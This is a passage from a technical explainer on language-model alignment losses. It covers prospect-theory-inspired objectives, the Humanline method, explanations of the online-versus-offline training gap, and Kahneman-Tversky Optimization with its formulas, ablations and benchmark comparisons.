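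Even a closer match to prospect theory wouldn't have to come from human psychology. *Prospect-Theory Behavior from Bellman Optimality in MDPs with Catastrophic States* (2026) models an agent that maximises expected reward in a world with one irreversible catastrophe. This setup alone produces an S-shaped value curve and extra sensitivity to losses. The model leaves out reference dependence and isn't meant to explain human behaviour, but it shows that both features can arise without any bias.

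Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. They say HALOs cannot be called categorically better than other losses, and they chose the name by analogy with "hardware-aware" algorithms, without claiming that a simple formula captures human behaviour. They also think the curve for money is "almost certainly different" from how people perceive text quality. They conclude that no HALO is best everywhere, because the right one depends on which built-in assumptions suit the setting. They want researchers to find out which value functions and reference points describe how people judge language, and how these vary between individuals and subject areas. They are less cautious in the paper's abstract, where they attribute part of DPO's success to its being a HALO.

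### Probability weighting and Humanline

The 2024 paper left out prospect theory's claim that people distort probabilities, giving too much weight to extreme outcomes and too little to ordinary ones. Ethayarajh and colleagues omitted it because users never see the full distribution of answers that a model could give. In *Humanline* (2025), Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh used it to explain why online training, on answers freshly sampled from the model, usually beats offline training on stored ones.

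The distortion applies to cumulative probabilities, such as the chance of winning at least a given amount:

$$\Omega(p) = \frac{p^\gamma}{\big(p^\gamma + (1-p)^\gamma\big)^{1/\gamma}}$$

A person with $\gamma = 1$ perceives probabilities accurately, but for most people $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a gamble has a 60% chance of paying \$50 and a 20% chance of paying \$100, so the chance of winning at least \$50 is 80%. If a player perceives that 80% correctly but perceives the 20% chance of \$100 as 30%, the \$100 prize gets a weight of 0.3 instead of 0.2, and the \$50 prize gets $0.8 - 0.3 = 0.5$ instead of 0.6.

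For a language model, the outcomes are the implied rewards of its possible answers. Let $\omega$ be the distribution of answers that a person perceives and $P$ the distribution that supplies the training answers. Liu and colleagues prove that the utility computed from $P$ differs from the person's subjective utility by at most $\lVert v \rVert_\infty \sqrt{2\,\text{KL}(\omega \,\|\, P)}$, where $\lVert v \rVert_\infty$ is the maximum absolute value of the value function. Training answers should therefore come from a distribution close to the perceived one. They then argue that the perceived distribution roughly matches what the current model produces, so fresh samples from that model are closer to it than answers from a better or worse model. This second step rests on an assumption that they illustrate with curves, but they have not measured how people perceive a model's range of answers.

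Fresh samples still lack the distortion found in human perception. In principle, a developer could add it by rejection sampling, which randomly discards tokens so that the rest follow the perceived distribution. Liu and colleagues prove that clipping is a limiting case of a generalised version of this procedure, in which the random cut-off becomes fixed. In their view, PPO and GRPO (a relative of PPO that scores each answer against others to the same prompt) already imitate human perception to some extent.

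The proof shows less than this suggests. Liu and colleagues first derive a version from prospect theory in which the random cut-off depends on a person's $\gamma$, which is at most 1. They then get clipping by letting the corresponding parameter grow without limit. The person's $\gamma$ no longer affects the result, and the developer can choose the clipping range freely.

The practical method makes two changes to an existing loss:

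- **Syncing:** every $k$ steps, the training program copies the policy's weights into the reference model. It does this after computing the loss but before updating the policy, so the reference stays slightly behind.
- **Clipping:** the program limits each token's probability ratio before it enters the loss, usually to between 0.22 and 4.48. GRPO, which already clips, then does so twice.

Liu and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with and without these changes. GPT-4.1 compared its answers to open-ended instructions with those of a GPT-4 Turbo baseline, which gave the following win rates after a correction for answer length:

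| Loss | Offline | Offline with humanline | Online | Online with humanline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | 17.4% | 22.2% | 22.5% | 22.8% |
| DPO | 18.1% | 24.8% | 25.0% | 26.8% |
| GRPO | 15.5% | 25.2% | 25.1% | 26.1% |

Online training had win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times those of offline training, and the humanline changes closed the gap using only stored answers. Without the length correction, the gap did not always close. The humanline changes raised offline KTO's uncorrected win rate only from 14.1% to 14.7%, compared with 19.5% for online KTO. On the larger Gemma 2 27B, humanline DPO led online DPO with the correction (67.5% to 66.5%) but trailed it without the correction (61.4% to 74.2%).

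Humanline GRPO on stored data trained more than six times faster than online GRPO, although copying the weights made it take about twice as long as ordinary offline GRPO. In mathematics, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and sampled new answers every 64 steps instead of every step, keeping the total amount of data the same. Ordinary GRPO became significantly worse, but the humanline version reached 59.3% accuracy on MATH500, the same as fully online training. Syncing the weights at every step made humanline training collapse, so they had to be synced less often.

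The quality of the stored answers still matters. With humanline DPO, Gemma 2 27B reached 56.3% when trained on answers from Llama 3 8B and 67.5% when trained on answers from Gemma 2 9B. Liu and colleagues found that developers can partly predict such problems from the probability the starting model assigns to the stored answers. Training on the least probable quarter gave significantly worse results than training on the rest.

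These experiments support the method more than the explanation for it. Syncing produced most of the improvement, but the theorem about distorted probabilities concerns clipping. Liu and colleagues justify syncing separately, arguing that the standard for judging a model should change as the model does. The mathematics result is also harder to explain by perception, since a program can check whether an answer is correct. Liu and colleagues suggest that perception may still matter because the model reasons in language. It is at least as natural to explain the results through optimisation, since updating the reference lets the model move further from its starting point and clipping limits the effect of any one outdated token. None of the experiments measures or varies human perception, so they can't distinguish between the two explanations.

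### A rival explanation of the online advantage

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, explain online training's advantage without appealing to perception. They note that a reward model learns from the same preferences as DPO, and that sampling more answers adds no new human judgements. They prove that online and offline training should reach the same policy under ideal conditions, including that the policy and the reward model can express the same reward functions. But when they trained Pythia models to summarise text, with the DPO loss in both cases and only the training data changed, online training did better by 10 to 12 percentage points.

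Swamy and colleagues argue that judging a summary is simpler than writing one, so a reward model can learn to judge from limited data. The second stage of online training then has to consider only policies that are optimal for a simple judge, while offline training has to search among all policies with the same data. If they are right, online training should lose its advantage when judging is as hard as writing. They first tested this with two-word summaries, which should be about as easy to write as to judge, and online training added only about one point. The second test scored summaries by their word overlap with a human-written reference. An accurate judge would have to know the reference and could write a summary by copying it, and online training added nothing in this test.

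This is stronger evidence than Liu and colleagues have for their explanation, because the theory correctly predicted where the effect would vanish. The perceptual account doesn't obviously explain either result. Its defenders could reply that human perception played no role in these tests because GPT-4o and an automatic metric did the judging, but by that reasoning the account shouldn't apply to automatically graded mathematics either.

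The two papers measure slightly different gaps, though. Swamy and colleagues trained their offline models on the original preference labels and used a reward model only for the online ones. Liu and colleagues used the same reward model to label both stored and fresh answers, so their comparison isolates the effect of where the answers came from, which seems to matter in its own right. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) found in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* that neither the variety nor the quality of stored answers convincingly explained the gap, but that offline training improved when the answers resembled the starting model's own. This fits the humanline method's dependence on answers that are probable under the starting model.

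More recent experiments with other methods also suggest that training on a model's own answers works better. In *CroCo* (2026), ordinary DPO on another model's answers improved EuroLLM-9B by at most 1.7 points, much less than training on its own answers did. The paper attributes the difference to the source of the answers rather than their quality, although the other model was only a third the size. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) credits fresh data, more than elaborate training objectives, for making reasoning more efficient.

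There may be no single explanation for every case. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, prove that RLHF, DPO and online DPO can each perform best, depending on how well the reward model represents the true reward and how well the policy represents the best behaviour.

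## KTO: learning from good and bad labels

Offline PPO had performed about as well as DPO at most model sizes using only rewards of +1 and −1. This suggested to Ethayarajh and colleagues that good and bad labels might be enough if the loss had the right shape. They designed Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) for such labels. Each training example has a prompt, one answer and a label of desirable or undesirable, so KTO can use a thumbs-down on a single answer directly.

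### How the loss works

Let $r_\theta(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ be the implied reward, here without the factor $\beta$, and let $z_0$ be the reference point. The KTO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[\lambda_y - v(x,y)\big], \qquad v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(r_\theta(x,y) - z_0)\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is desirable} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r_\theta(x,y))\big) & \text{if } y \text{ is undesirable} \end{cases}$$

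The weight $\lambda_y$ is $\lambda_D$ for a desirable answer and $\lambda_U$ for an undesirable one. Training lowers the loss by moving desirable answers above the reference point and undesirable ones below it.

KTO replaces prospect theory's power function, which is hard to optimise, with the logistic curve $\sigma$. Both curves flatten with distance from the reference point. But the logistic curve is symmetric, so KTO has no loss aversion when the two weights are equal, as they are by default. The parameter $\beta$ controls how soon the curve flattens, and Ethayarajh and colleagues found 0.1 close to the best value on most datasets.

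Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, both weights are 1 and the reference point is 2. A desirable answer with an implied reward of 12 is 10 above the reference point, so its value is $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$ and its loss is 0.27. If a user had marked the same answer undesirable, its loss would be 0.73. For a 100-token answer, a reward of 12 means that each token is on average about 13% more likely than under the reference model.

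How strongly an example affects the model's update depends on the slope of the curve, $\sigma(u)(1-\sigma(u))$, where $u$ is $\beta$ times the distance from the reference point. The slope is 0.25 at the reference point and 0.197 for the answer above. For a desirable answer with an implied reward of −58, it is only 0.0025, about one-eightieth of the slope for the answer above. DPO, by contrast, gives the most weight to the pairs that the implied reward ranks most wrongly.

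An answer labelled "good" that has become so improbable may well be mislabelled, in which case it is best ignored. But it may also be a correct answer that is hard to learn, and KTO will then barely learn from it. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge this risk of underfitting and suggest a lower $\beta$ and more passes through the data. With $\beta = 0.01$, the slope for the same answer would be about 92% of its maximum.

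The protection against bad labels also takes time to appear. When training starts from the reference model, every implied reward is 0, so mislabelled examples influence training as much as any others. They lose influence only if the rest of the data moves their implied rewards in the opposite direction from their labels.

The reference point is meant to be the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, which is the average implied reward of the policy's own answers. Measuring it properly would require sampling new answers from the policy throughout training. KTO instead pairs each prompt in a batch with an answer to a different prompt, averages the implied rewards of these mismatched pairs, and replaces a negative average with zero. It treats the result as a constant when computing the update, which makes training more stable.

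The reference point is meant to stop the policy from lowering the loss in a generic way. If training only makes a certain style of text more likely after any prompt, the mismatched pairs become more likely too, so the reference point rises and the loss hardly improves. The policy has to learn what makes a particular answer suit its prompt. The estimate of the reference point is rough because the policy would almost never give the tax answer to the pasta question. It is also noisy in small batches, and Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer*, the documentation for its public implementation, recommends at least four examples per step.

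The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ correct for unequal amounts of good and bad feedback. Ethayarajh and colleagues originally recommended making the total weight of the desirable examples between 1 and 4/3 times that of the undesirable ones. With 1,000 desirable and 10,000 undesirable examples, $\lambda_U$ would be 1 and $\lambda_D$ between 10 and 13.3. They noted in an early version of the paper that this range favours gains over losses, the opposite of what Kahneman and Tversky found in people. The best ratio varies. On UltraFeedback it was 1 to 1, and a developer who mainly wants to avoid bad answers can raise $\lambda_U$. Neither the recommended range nor Hugging Face's default of 1 for both weights fits human loss aversion, although Hugging Face describes the weights as reflecting it.

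### Tests against DPO

In their 2024 experiments, Ethayarajh and colleagues split each preference pair into one desirable and one undesirable example, so that KTO and DPO trained on the same text. After SFT, KTO matched or outperformed DPO on Pythia and Llama models from 1 to 30 billion parameters, with GPT-4 as the judge.

KTO's advantage was larger without SFT. It beat DPO on the Llama models with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters, significantly at 7 and 30 billion. On the two larger models, KTO was the only method in the comparison that did about as well without SFT as after it. DPO without SFT made answers much longer, and the models tended to ramble and invent whole conversations. KTO kept answers at about the length that SFT produced.

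The KTO examples came from pairs, so the pairing itself might have helped. To test this, the team discarded up to 90% of the desirable examples for Llama 7B, kept all the undesirable ones and adjusted the weights. KTO still beat DPO. They also trained Mistral-7B on the OpenAssistant conversations with only one answer per prompt, which cut the data by 72%. GPT-4 preferred this model's answers to those in the dataset 63.1% of the time, compared with 60.0% for DPO and 65.2% for KTO on all the data. The margins of error are almost 4 points, so these figures show that KTO can work without pairs but not that it is better than DPO.

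The difference between KTO and DPO was clearer in human evaluation. Workers at an annotation company compared answers from the Mistral models with the dataset's answers, making 214 comparisons for each method. KTO won 72.9% and DPO 62.1%, a significant difference. The workers did not compare KTO and DPO directly. They agreed with GPT-4 only about two-thirds of the time, which is a reason for caution about the many results that rely on GPT-4's judgments.

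The largest gains came when the team trained Zephyr, a model derived from Mistral-7B, on UltraFeedback. The table gives the model's scores on GSM8K (school mathematics problems), BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks), TyDi QA (questions in several languages) and AlpacaEval 2 (open-ended instructions), and an average that also includes a knowledge test and a coding test.

| Training | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard | TyDi QA | AlpacaEval 2 | Average of six |
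|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 39.0 | 46.3 | 36.3 | 6.4 | 35.9 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 36.5 | 7.8 | 36.1 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 31.2 | 12.5 | 39.9 |
| KTO, one answer per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 | 37.7 | 11.6 | 39.7 |
| KTO, reference point fixed at 0 | 49.5 | 49.0 | 29.0 | 12.1 | 38.1 |
| KTO, no flattening for losses | 42.5 | 43.2 | 36.6 | 7.4 | 36.4 |
| KTO, no reference model | 47.5 | 51.6 | 36.8 | 9.7 | 38.8 |
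| KTO, straight-line value function | 42.0 | 6.1 | 33.6 | 10.3 | 29.7 |

Replacing DPO with KTO raised the GSM8K score by 13.5 points, but the TyDi QA score fell by more than 5 points, to below its level after SFT alone. The knowledge and coding scores changed by less than a point.

The variants in the lower half of the table show which parts of the loss matter. Fixing the reference point at 0 lowered the average score by 1.8 points. Changing the curve so that it no longer flattens for losses lowered it by 3.5 points and left the model barely ahead of DPO. In this variant, the answers furthest on the wrong side of the reference point affect training most, much as they do in DPO, so most of KTO's advantage on this dataset seems to come from giving them little weight. Replacing the curve with a straight line lowered the average most, but about three-quarters of that drop came from a collapse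 on one benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard.

Prospect theory predicts a curve that flattens for losses, but anyone worried about wrong labels would also choose a loss function that limits the influence of extreme examples, even without a theory of human perception. As with Humanline's result in mathematics, human perception is unlikely to explain the gain on GSM8K, especially since GPT-4 supplied the training labels.

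### Utility and contradictory preferences

Ethayarajh and colleagues also give theoretical reasons why KTO might beat DPO on the same data. One is that a model can fit preferences perfectly without making people any happier. Suppose two answers have rewards of 1 and 0. Raising both by 10 leaves the Bradley-Terry preferences unchanged. But if the reference point stays at 0 and $\beta$ is 1, the logistic values of the answers rise from 0.73 and 0.50 to almost 1. Preferences alone therefore don't determine how much people value the answers.

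The proof assumes that the reference point stays fixed, which the current version of the paper states explicitly. If people judge an answer against other answers to the same prompt, their reference point also rises by 10 and the values don't change.

Another argument concerns people who disagree. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B, and 40% prefer B. DPO's loss is lowest when the gap between the scaled implied rewards equals $\log(0.6/0.4)$. The trained model's odds of giving A over B are then

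$$\frac{\pi_\theta(A \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(B \mid x)} = \left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/\beta} \cdot \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B \mid x)}$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, DPO multiplies the reference model's odds by $1.5^{10} \approx 58$, so the trained model favours the minority's answer only if the reference model already favoured it by more than about 58 to 1. The threshold falls to about 1.5 to 1 for a 51/49 split and rises to over three billion to 1 for a 90/10 split. DPO's worst case is therefore a realistic concern mainly when opinion is close to even.

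KTO splits these preferences into separate labels. 60% of annotators label A desirable and 40% label it undesirable, and B gets the reverse. With equal weights, the opposing labels mostly cancel, leaving a net push of 20% upwards for A and 20% downwards for B. At an even split they cancel completely, which matches an early version of the paper, where two people with opposite preferences left the policy unchanged.

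Ethayarajh and colleagues have since narrowed their claim about uneven splits. In the November 2024 version, they stated that the optimal KTO policy always gives the majority's answer. In the current version, they state only that the KTO update makes the majority's answer more likely relative to the minority's. The narrower claim is easier to defend because the earlier proof treats the reference point as fixed, although it moves with the policy during training. The update also weakens as answers move away from the reference point, so training may stop long before it reaches the optimum.

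The narrower claim also weakens the contrast with DPO, which raises the relative likelihood of the majority's answer too, by a factor of up to 58 in this example. The theorem now compares where DPO stops with the direction in which KTO moves. It no longer guarantees that KTO would lead the model to prefer the majority's answer when the reference model strongly favours the minority's.

Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that siding with the majority is not always desirable, because it conflicts with many theories of fairness, including that of the philosopher John Rawls, who judged social arrangements by how they treat the worst-off. Their training data also come from groups that don't represent the wider population, so the majority among annotators may be a minority elsewhere. Because people's tastes adapt to the models they use, deploying such models widely could also make preferences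 more uniform.

DPO has a milder form of the same problem. If the reference model gives A and B equal probability, DPO leaves B with about 1.7% of their combined probability at $\beta = 0.1$ and 40% at $\beta = 1$. KTO's loss has no such stopping point when the reference point is fixed. Changing the weights offers a crude alternative to majority rule. With $\lambda_U = 2$ and $\lambda_D = 1$, the 60/40 split pushes both answers down, B four times as strongly as A, and probability moves to other answers. Ethayarajh and colleagues call for losses that settle disagreements in more varied ways. They add that cheap binary feedback makes it easier to hear from under-represented groups and to train separate models for different users.

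### Choosing between KTO and DPO

Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend KTO when the feedback is already binary, especially if one label is much more common than the other. A company could use signals it already records, such as whether a support ticket was resolved or a conversation led to a sale. Scores can also become labels, for example by counting everything above the average as desirable.

For preference pairs, Ethayarajh and colleagues expect DPO to do better when the data contain little noise and few contradictions, because KTO may underfit. They expect KTO to do better on noisy data from many people, and they place most public datasets, including SHP, in that group. The advice is sensible but hard to apply in advance, because they don't specify how much noise makes KTO the better choice.

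Later comparisons have been less favourable to KTO. In the Humanline experiments, KTO trailed DPO slightly with stored answers and more clearly with fresh ones. The reward model that labelled those answers gave each one a single score, so the resulting preferences couldn't contradict one another. DPO's lead therefore fits the advice to use it when preferences are consistent.

In *Comparative Analysis of Preference-Informed Alignment Techniques for Language Model Alignment*, Koh trained Mistral-7B with several methods, including RLHF, DPO and KTO, and also found that DPO did best across dialogue, summarisation and AlpacaEval 2. This was a student project for a Stanford course, so it deserves less weight than a larger study, but it used the same base model as the human evaluation that KTO won. The ranking of DPO and KTO evidently depends on the data and the training set-up as well as the model.

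### Variants and uptake

KTO is easy to try because Hugging Face includes it in TRL, its library for training language models. TRL accepts binary labels directly and splits preference pairs automatically. It also handles models that process images or call external tools. According to Hugging Face, some users have trained successfully on only good or only bad examples, though the company advises a cautious learning rate when all the examples are bad. TRL also offers a related loss without the estimated reference point, intended for cases where the desirable answers are better than the model's usual output.

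Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues adapted KTO to image generators in Diffusion-KTO, which learns from a good or bad label on each image. They used it to finetune Stable Diffusion v1-5 and report that the resulting images match human preferences better.

Jindal, Sang and colleagues (2026) applied KTO to diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage in parallel instead of writing it from left to right. KTO's implied reward depends on the exact probability of an answer, which is impractical to compute for these models, so their version, ELBO-KTO, uses an approximation. The trained model won 65.9% and 62.3% of comparisons with the original model in two tests. This is good evidence that binary labels can improve such a model, but a comparison with the original model doesn't show whether preference pairs would have worked better.

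*MR-Align* (2025) builds on KTO's loss to make reasoning models more factually accurate, and cites KTO's tolerance of unequal numbers of good and bad labels as an advantage.
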